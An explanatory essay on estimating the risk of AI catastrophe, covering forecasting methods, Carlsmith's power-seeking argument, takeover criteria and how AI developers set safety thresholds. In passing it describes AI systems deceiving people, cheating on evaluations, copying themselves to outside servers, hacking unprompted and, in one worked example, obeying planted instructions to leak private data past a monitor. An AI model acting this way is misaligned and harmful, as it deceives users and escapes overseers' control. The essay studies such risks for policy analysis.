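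Researchers can use theory to estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to how often larger asteroids hit the Earth, then use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Some forecasters have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, but these estimates don't cover whether people could control such an AI.

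People who use the same model can still disagree about the probability. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

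That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who relies on judgement doesn't have to explain her estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimate still needs evidence or a theory behind it. Most AI forecasts rely on judgement. Beard and colleagues reviewed published estimates for 13 kinds of existential hazard, and every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

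### What can discipline a degree of belief

A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, can answer that "5%" doesn't have to be based on a frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to this in principle, but they argue that nothing constrains these particular beliefs. The Bayesian therefore has to explain what could constrain them.

Coherence is one check. Someone who gives extinction by 2070 a 10% chance can't give extinction by 2100 a 5% chance. She also has to revise her beliefs consistently when evidence arrives. Suppose Ann gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance and Ben gives it 0.1%, and researchers then catch a model secretly copying itself to an outside server. If both think this discovery is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, each multiplies their odds by three:

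Ann: 5/95 × 3 = 15/95, which is a probability of 13.6%

Ben: 0.1/99.9 × 3 = 0.3/99.9, which is a probability of 0.3%

Both are more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 45. Ten independent discoveries of this strength would bring both above 98%. After one or two, their beliefs depend mostly on where they started, which is why Beard and colleagues say that starting beliefs matter much more in the study of existential risk than in most of science. Coherence also doesn't determine how strong the evidence is, so someone who thinks an ordinary software bug explains the copying may hardly change her mind.

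The other way to check forecasts is to score them. A common rule, the Brier score, assigns a forecast f the value (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f = p, so she expects to do best by reporting what she believes.

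Narayanan and Kapoor reply that exaggerating tiny probabilities barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

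These huge numbers come mostly from giving the two forecasters different events, so that luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. An organiser could expose gross exaggeration with only several hundred questions if they were all about unlikely events. As with the 300 clean test runs, if someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. But a good record on volcanoes and coups might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example that nobody would believe aliens were about to land just because the person predicting it was good at forecasting elections.

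### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster can also show her reasoning by splitting a catastrophe into steps and giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

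| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
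| Some systems in use do seek power, with very large effects, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total depends heavily on steps that nobody can measure well. If we raise the two 40% figures, for the difficulty of building safe systems and for permanent disempowerment, to 70%, the total becomes:

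0.65 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.157, or about 16%

If we lower both to 10%, the total is about 0.3%. Reasonable people could hold either pair of views, and their totals would differ by a factor of 49.

Each probability also assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, people's attempts to control it have failed badly at least once. An assessor should therefore consider permanent disempowerment more likely in that world than she does today. If she uses today's figure, her overall probability will be too low. Carlsmith added an appendix on such problems with multi-step arguments.

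He called his 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He said he mainly wanted to make debate more productive, not to promote a number. The steps help with this because people can argue about them separately and compare some of them with events. People could check, for example, whether the damage exceeded $1 trillion, but whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is partly a question of values, as in the dispute over Bostrom's definition.

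*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument down further, for example by separating out the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. There is now evidence on this claim, since GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. EleutherAI, an AI research group, recommends building models of AI risk partly so that observers who read a new report of scheming every month can update a particular number in the model and see how much the total changes. Someone still has to decide how much to change that number.

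### Whether forecasters converge

The teams at the ammonia store largely agreed about a pipe once they were all assuming the same length. If AI forecasters are estimating a fact from shared evidence, one might expect them to move closer together when they exchange arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They forecast alone and in teams over several months, and could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

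| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

FRI found that few participants changed their minds. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so FRI rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, and agreement under that rule would not have proved much. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that participants in a future tournament could do well under the same rule by staying close to the published medians, even if those medians are wrong.

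FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. After long discussions, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. FRI also asked the participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%, so part of their disagreement was about how soon AI would do serious harm and how bad it would be.

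A question can have a factual answer even when people keep disagreeing about it, as historians can for decades about who committed a murder. But this persistent disagreement does count against the idea that today's evidence fixes a single reasonable number, as Jaynes's view of probability would require. Jaynes could answer that the participants didn't share all their background knowledge. That seems right, because FRI traced many of their disagreements to worldviews that went well beyond AI, though no briefing document could convey a whole worldview.

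Wording can also change the result. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a specific case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted herself, but the researchers as a group did not have one stable opinion.

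Even a perfectly worded survey can produce group estimates that are inconsistent with each other. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying a group's median answers can give a different result from its median estimate of the whole risk. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction, if superintelligence arrives, at 1%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives total risks of 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the two median answers instead gives 50% × 50% = 25%.

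Forecasters' accuracy on AI progress is easier to check. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so the superforecasters did worse on this question. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer superforecasters' estimates to AI experts', if either is to be used, because trained forecasters have often done better than specialists. One question is weak evidence, and someone can underestimate progress in mathematics while being right about extinction. But the result shows that errors about AI aren't always exaggerations.

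Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect extinction forecasts to err mostly on the high side. They argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that forecasters might also underestimate the risk for other reasons, but leave these aside because people cite high estimates to justify restricting AI.

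### A risk assessment for a whole system

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with meltdowns and responded with event trees and fault trees. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for general-purpose AI, with a workbook that leads assessors through it:

1. The assessors choose how deep the assessment will go and what period it covers. They record how the system works, where people will use it and which safeguards it has.
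2. They go through a list of features under four headings, which are the system's capabilities, its expert knowledge, the access and tools it has, and the parts of society it could affect.
3. For each feature, they imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and look for new ways to cause harm. They include harm the system could do by succeeding at something as well as by failing.
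4. They trace a causal path from the feature to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
5. They place the harm in one of six bands of severity. They also estimate the likelihood of each step, combine these estimates and choose one of nine likelihood bands for the whole path.
6. They write down their evidence, assumptions and doubts, and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong.
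7. If members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasons and estimate again. The workbook then converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9 for a report card.

One of their examples is an AI agent that reads outside documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the agent later retrieves it, and it sends private data to a stranger. With invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone plants such a document this year, a 50% chance that the agent then retrieves it, a 30% chance that it obeys and a 10% chance that the message gets past a monitor:

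0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.003

The assessor would record a broad range of probabilities rather than 0.3%, because she doesn't know enough to justify a precise figure. Evidence can support some of the steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, she could cite this as partial support for her estimate, after considering how closely the test resembled ordinary use. A critic could then challenge that step by repeating the test.

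The result is much harder to check for an unprecedented catastrophe. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that such estimates are subjective, hard to validate and perhaps not perfectly reproducible. An exercise like the one at the ammonia store, with several teams assessing the same AI system, would at least show how much their answers differ.

The risk level on the report card isn't a best estimate, either, because the team uses the highest well-justified figure if assessors still disagree after discussion. That may be a sensible precaution against underestimating the risk, but it mixes caution into the estimate, which MacGillivray wanted analysts to avoid. The report card can also understate the total risk, because it shows the highest risk level among the scenarios rather than their combined risk. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance that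 at least one occurs is about 10%. A reader would have to notice this from a separate table that counts the scenarios in each band.

### Comparing real systems with what a takeover needs

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, avoids giving a number. Baum, a risk researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists seven characteristics that earlier writers thought AI might need to take over the world, then looks for them in real language models. His model is:

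R = P_T(C₁, …, C₆) × P_K(C₇)

In Baum's model, R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that the AI could take over, which depends on six capabilities. P_K is the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results if it could, which depends on the AI's goals. Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues call the model "stylized" in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, and Baum says it isn't complete or precise enough to calculate the risk.

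| Characteristic | What Baum found in models up to 2024 | What a takeover might need |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Models produced training data that made them better at mathematics or coding | Broad improvement that feeds on itself |
| Strategy | Models failed simple planning tasks | Long plans that work against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | A model lied to a worker to get past a test meant to keep out robots | Manipulation of people and institutions in open-ended situations |
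| Hacking | Models helped human hackers | Hacking on its own initiative |
| Technology research | Models helped scientists but also made up false science | Leading the development of new technologies |
| Economic productivity | Models made some workers more productive | Earning large resources or running an economy without people |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear, because models might only be reproducing patterns in text | Goals that lead it to take over with catastrophic results |

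Planning was the largest gap between what the models of the time could do and what a takeover would need. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, it produced "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. Baum concluded that the models fell far short of takeover ability. He thought future models were probably low-risk too, but added that other well-informed people would disagree and that there might be no real experts on the probability.

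That conclusion about existing models is now out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and Astra worked out most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 and took control of AISI's hardest simulated network. None of this is close to taking over the world, but models now also hack without being used by someone who wants to hack.

Baum's list has held up better than his conclusion. He recommended watching these seven characteristics and governing AI more strictly if they changed significantly. Researchers can watch them without agreeing on a probability. But Baum warns that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. The list also sets no threshold for each one, and a model's goals are much harder to observe than its hacking.

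### Forecasts that change the risk

AI developers and governments can respond to a forecast of catastrophe, whereas an asteroid doesn't respond to astronomers' estimates. Beard and colleagues note that people may do more about a threat if they take it more seriously. They generally interpret estimates as assuming that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect this assumption usually overstates the danger because it leaves out future safety measures.

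A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that it is hard to assess AI risk by assuming that nobody tries to reduce it. For climate change, we can imagine a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But a company that wants to sell an AI system also wants it to do what customers ask, so some safety work is part of ordinary product development. Two forecasters could therefore give different probabilities by assuming different amounts of safety work.

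If people respond to a forecast, publishing it can make it wrong. Suppose the risk would be 12% if nobody published anything, and each percentage point in a published forecast f prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a point:

risk = 12 − 0.5f

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 12% if no forecast is published, and people react to a published forecast by lowering the risk by half the forecast figure. A forecaster who publishes 12% brings the risk down to 6%, so her forecast is too high. If she publishes 8%, the risk falls to 12% − 0.5 × 8% = 8%, so her forecast is still right after people have reacted to it.

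Sometimes no single forecast of the probability of catastrophe can be correct, because publishing it changes the risk. Suppose governments act only on forecasts of at least 10%, and their action cuts the risk from 12% to 4%. Any forecast of 10% or more would then reduce the risk to 4%, while any lower forecast would leave it at 12%, so every figure would be wrong. The forecaster can still be right if she publishes both conditional estimates, 12% without action and 4% with it.

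A forecast of AI catastrophe changes the risk only by changing what people do, so the risk is socially constructed only in the causal sense, as with anti-lock brakes. If everyone read the forecast and carried on as before, the danger from the AI systems would stay the same.

A forecast of disaster can change how likely the disaster is, which makes the forecast harder to judge afterwards. If someone forecasts a 50% chance of disaster and none follows, the forecast may have been wrong, people may have been lucky, or the forecast may have led them to prevent the disaster. A forecast can also make disaster more likely, for instance if a government reads that AI will soon give its owner enormous power and decides to build it faster than its rivals.

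### No chance, an unknown chance and a useless estimate

People who say that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't a fact may mean that no objective chance exists. This follows if the world is deterministic and only repeatable set-ups, such as coin tosses and test runs, have chances strictly between 0 and 1. Carlsmith's 5% estimate could then be neither a correct nor an incorrect measurement of a chance, but it could still be incoherent or rest on a mistake about what AI systems can do. It also reports a fact about Carlsmith, namely his degree of belief in April 2021.

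They may instead mean that there is a chance but nobody knows what it is. If that chance is a single-case propensity, the world in 2021 could have had a definite tendency to produce a catastrophe by 2070, which would change as people built new systems and safeguards. When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, he might have been correcting an error, or the chance itself might have risen, and we could not find out which by measuring it.

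Narayanan and Kapoor make a different claim, that the estimates are useless for public policy. This doesn't follow from either of the other two claims. A degree of belief can guide a decision without matching an objective chance, especially if the same option is best at every probability in a plausible range. And a true chance that nobody could estimate wouldn't help a government decide anything.

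Their own policy advice also relies on judgements about probability, such as that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay replied that if forecasts are as unreliable as they argue, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. They could answer that it is easier to tell whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to say how large the risk is. This is often true, but forecasters can say the same. In Carlsmith's calculation, if a safeguard halves the chance that AI systems seek power in ways that have very large effects, and doesn't change the other steps, it also halves the total probability, whether that was 0.3% or 16%. Researchers can look for evidence about such a safeguard by testing existing systems.

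## How much evidence of danger is enough, and who decides

Tests of AI systems and their safeguards rarely remove all doubt, but a company still has to decide whether to release a model. It can mistake a safe model for a dangerous one or miss a real danger. Philosophers of science call the chance of making either mistake "inductive risk", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Carl Hempel.

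Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that inductive risk brings values into science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He said we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

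Heather Douglas extended this argument in 2000 to choices scientists make before they accept or reject a hypothesis. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour is more likely to raise a false alarm about dioxin, while one who counts them all as healthy is more likely to miss a danger. METR faced a similar choice in deciding how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

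Institutions already adjust their standards of evidence to the consequences of error. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) quotes Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. She rejects the idea of exempting scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors, because we don't exempt anyone else.

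### A threshold for acting

We can calculate how likely a danger has to be before a precaution is worth taking. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. We measure both losses against the outcome of the correct decision.

Someone who acts makes a mistake only if there is no danger, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p)F. Someone who doesn't act makes a mistake only if there is a danger, so the expected cost is pM. Acting is better when:

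pM > (1 − p)F, so p > F/(F + M)

If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, we should act when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

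Many precautions prevent only part of the harm. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction e of damage D, it is worth taking when p > C/(eD). Here are some invented figures for a danger that would do $100 billion of damage:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the damage it prevents | Worth taking if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the danger | $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Monitor every use of the model | $100 million | 20% | 0.5% |
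| Cancel the release | $10 billion | 90% | 11% |

Someone who thinks the danger has a 2% probability should therefore pay for the study or the monitoring, but shouldn't cancel the release. So whether there is enough evidence of danger depends on which response people are considering.

An objectivist can accept this reasoning, because p could still be a fact about the world. But F and M depend on what people value. Someone who thinks a disaster that kills a thousand people at once is worse than a thousand separate deaths will use a larger M than someone who only counts deaths, and so will act on weaker evidence.

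### Jeffrey's division of labour

If values affect only the threshold, scientists might be able to let other people set it. Richard Jeffrey proposed this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it. One of his reasons was that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes, so the consequences of being wrong about it vary.

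Suppose researchers find a 3% chance that an AI agent can break into a widely used type of server. A hospital with a threshold of 1% should take precautions, while a small games company with a threshold of 20% need not. If the researchers announced only that they had "rejected" the danger, they would have made the hospital's decision for it. In MacGillivray's ideal, analysts similarly give their best estimate and planners add the caution.

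Rudner had already answered this proposal in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right figure for the evidence, and that she could be wrong about that too. A Bayesian can reply that having a degree of belief doesn't require accepting a hypothesis about it. For example, someone can be fairly sure it will rain without first concluding that she is fairly sure.

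Jeffrey's proposal is a good reply about belief, but it doesn't help as much with published research. Before publishing 3%, the scientist has to stop collecting data, choose a model and classify the doubtful slides. Other reasonable choices might have given 1% or 6%. She can report the most important choices and how much they affect the result, but she can't report a separate probability for every slide. The proposal therefore removes the largest value judgement from scientists' work, but they still have to make many small ones.

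### What a textbook can say and what a regulator can do

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson describes a "scientific corpus" that consists, roughly, of what a detailed textbook could state without reservation. Anyone who wants to add a new effect to it has to prove that the effect exists, so science is generally stricter about false alarms than about misses. The usual test of statistical significance also guards against false alarms but not against misses.

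Policymakers can rely on the corpus, but they can also act on data too weak for a textbook. Hansson's example is a new chemical whose first toxicity tests give some reason to suspect harm but don't prove it. Suppose these tests leave a 20% probability that the chemical harms people. A textbook shouldn't call it harmful on that evidence, but a regulator that acts at a 1% probability of harm should restrict it. An airline should likewise delay a flight if it suspects a serious engine defect, even though the engine may turn out to be fine.

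Hansson thinks it would be a strange coincidence if science and policy always needed the same strength of evidence. If the standards differ, policymakers can be justified in taking precautions before anyone has proved the danger, even though the lack of proof is a common argument against doing so. But they still need a scientifically plausible indication of danger.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

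OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it had settled how dangerous the model was. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

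On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to assign Astra the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also made a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts leading the work, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating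 system from an ordinary user's account.

In August, OpenAI was acting directly on data, like Hansson's regulator. Temporary precautions can make sense while testing continues. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of F, a miss causes a loss of 99F, and the probability of danger is 5%. The expected loss is 0.95F from permanent precautions and 0.05 × 99F = 4.95F from ignoring the danger. If a pause and some further tests cause a loss of 0.1F and settle the question, they are much better than either. Real tests are less conclusive than this, but they can still be worth a short delay.

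However, "cannot rule out" is a vague standard, because hardly anyone can completely rule out a capability. OpenAI didn't say how probable the Critical level had to be before it would act, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the same standard to its next model. The definition is also vague about how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. Wrongly accepting the hypothesis that they were would mean missing a danger, so Rudner's argument calls for stronger evidence. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That rate would be worrying if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also used software to detect and block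 harmful requests.

False alarms also cause harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computers against attack. If a monitor stops an engineer from repairing a flaw, an attacker may find it first. F therefore includes some security risks as well as OpenAI's lost time and money.

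Anthropic similarly decided that its models had reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. It made the second judgement in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even though the card said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement could be correct, since helping attackers doesn't necessarily mean helping them make a novel weapon. But if it is wrong, many people could die, so Anthropic should need stronger evidence to say that a model hasn't reached the threshold than to say that it has.

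### Later changes to the thresholds

OpenAI asked for more evidence before it let later models advance. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release. OpenAI had also introduced "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

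At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to share a set of capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each one. It suggests basing the thresholds on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower.

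A single number would be a less vague threshold than "many" hardened systems, but perplexity is only indirectly related to danger. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies. The figures also don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at hacking without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

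### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He calls this "big bang, low bar". The principle follows from the threshold formula, because F/(F + M) falls towards zero as M grows. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1% when a miss does 99 units and about one in a million when a miss does a million.

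Price's main example is the *Challenger* disaster. The day before the launch, managers at the company that supplied the shuttle's seals backed their engineers' call for a delay, then overruled them after NASA officials objected angrily. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom Feynman asked estimated about 1 in 100. If the threshold for delaying a launch had been 1 in 1,000, management's figure would have supported launching and the engineers' figure would have supported a delay. A low threshold therefore doesn't help much if managers can choose which estimate to compare with it.

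Price applies the principle to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed warnings of extinction as fearmongering. He objects that leading AI scientists had given these warnings, and that anyone who wants to set such a warning aside has to be extremely confident that it is wrong. He doesn't claim that the warnings are correct. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk that AI kills everyone.

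That limit seems too strict as a threshold for stopping AI development. With 8 billion lives at stake, a threshold of 1 in 10 million implies that a false alarm costs no more than about 800 lives:

800/(800 + 8,000,000,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

If stopping AI delayed medical treatments that would have saved 8 million people, the threshold would be about 0.1%, or 10,000 times as high. But Price is mainly discussing when to take a danger seriously, and studying a danger costs very little, so his principle supports research much more strongly than it supports a ban.

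Critics worry that the principle would let any imagined disaster justify stopping any activity, an objection known as "Pascal's mugging". Suppose a stranger says that your next email will somehow kill 8 billion people. If you give his claim even a tiny probability, the expected harm may seem large enough that you shouldn't send the email. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but replies that experts should decide which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities people assign to an AI disaster are far from tiny.

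His reply depends on those probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. But there are two other ways to answer the objection. First, making a threat larger doesn't add evidence for it. If the stranger raises his claim from a thousand deaths to 8 billion, he gives you no new reason to believe him, and probably a reason to believe him less. The probability that his claim is true can therefore fall as fast as the harm grows.

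Second, people can imagine a disaster resulting from either choice. Another stranger could say that 8 billion people will die if you *don't* send the email. F then equals M, so the threshold is 50% and you should choose whichever option is less likely to cause a disaster. If you have no evidence for either claim, you can ignore both.

The AI case is different, because Bostrom and others have described how a catastrophe could happen and researchers have found some of the behaviour it would require. But people can also fear disasters from stopping AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues against a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He runs Anthropic, which would lose a lot of money if development stopped, but his argument could still be right. If it is, the low bar for evidence also applies to the dangers of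 a halt, and Price's principle alone can't settle whether to halt.

Price also considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He replies that the AI case differs from NASA's only in degree, since NASA had no large trials of cold launches either. People often have to choose between acting and doing nothing with only rough expert judgements to go on.

### Assessment, management and deliberation

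If scientists estimate p and somebody else chooses F and M, institutions can try to separate the two jobs. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set out the best-known version in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Assessors identify a hazard, estimate how harm rises with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results. Managers then weigh the risk against costs and other concerns. The Council wanted agencies to keep these tasks conceptually distinct, but it didn't recommend giving them to separate organisations.

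*Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* (2010) gives two reasons for separating them. Citizens want management to serve society's goals, so elected officials should control it. They also don't want political views to influence the facts, so unelected scientists should do the assessment. But the paper compares a risk assessment with an example of good science and finds that both involve values from outside science. Critics have long complained that the separation therefore hides some value judgements in the assessment, where the people affected have no say in them.

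The Council had seen part of this problem. It knew that assessors often have to choose between plausible assumptions, for example when they use tumours in rats to predict cancer in people, and it recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance. Guidelines stop an assessor from picking whichever assumption gives a convenient answer, but whoever writes them still has to balance false alarms against missed dangers.

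*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by another committee of the Council, proposed combining analysis with deliberation. Officials, scientists and affected people would discuss what the problem was before the scientists collected data, and again as results arrived. For Astra, hospital security staff might have asked how often a monitor would stop them from repairing a flaw. OpenAI's engineers could then have measured this, which would have improved everyone's estimate of F. But deliberation takes time, and companies release new models every few months.

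Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, went further in changing who may judge the evidence. They distinguish three kinds of problem by how uncertain the facts are and how much is at stake:

| Kind of work | Uncertainty and stakes | How people handle the cost of errors | Who checks the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Low | Standard statistical limits | Other scientists and users of the results |
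| Professional consultancy | Moderate | An expert's judgement | The expert's colleagues and clients |
| Post-normal science | Either one is high | Open argument about values and the burden of proof | Everyone with a stake in the problem |

Funtowicz and Ravetz call this last group an "extended peer community". Its members can contribute evidence that specialists lack, such as knowledge of local conditions. For example, residents were the first to notice a pattern in the vague symptoms that doctors later recognised as Lyme disease. Funtowicz and Ravetz answer the objection that residents are biased and don't know the theory by arguing that experts are also biased and often lack practical knowledge.

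The Lyme case is a good argument for listening to residents, but it doesn't support the paper's further claim that nobody can realistically separate facts from values in such problems. The residents' concern for their health didn't affect whether ticks carry the disease. An extended peer community may also fail to agree, and somebody would still have to make any urgent decisions. Public discussion eventually led to a consensus against lead in petrol, even without conclusive evidence, but experts kept changing their minds about how dangerous dioxin was.

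### Who judges AI developers

A developer that assesses its own models handles both risk assessment and risk management. At OpenAI, the company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This can keep assessment and management conceptually distinct, as the National Research Council wanted in 1983. But the company bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger.

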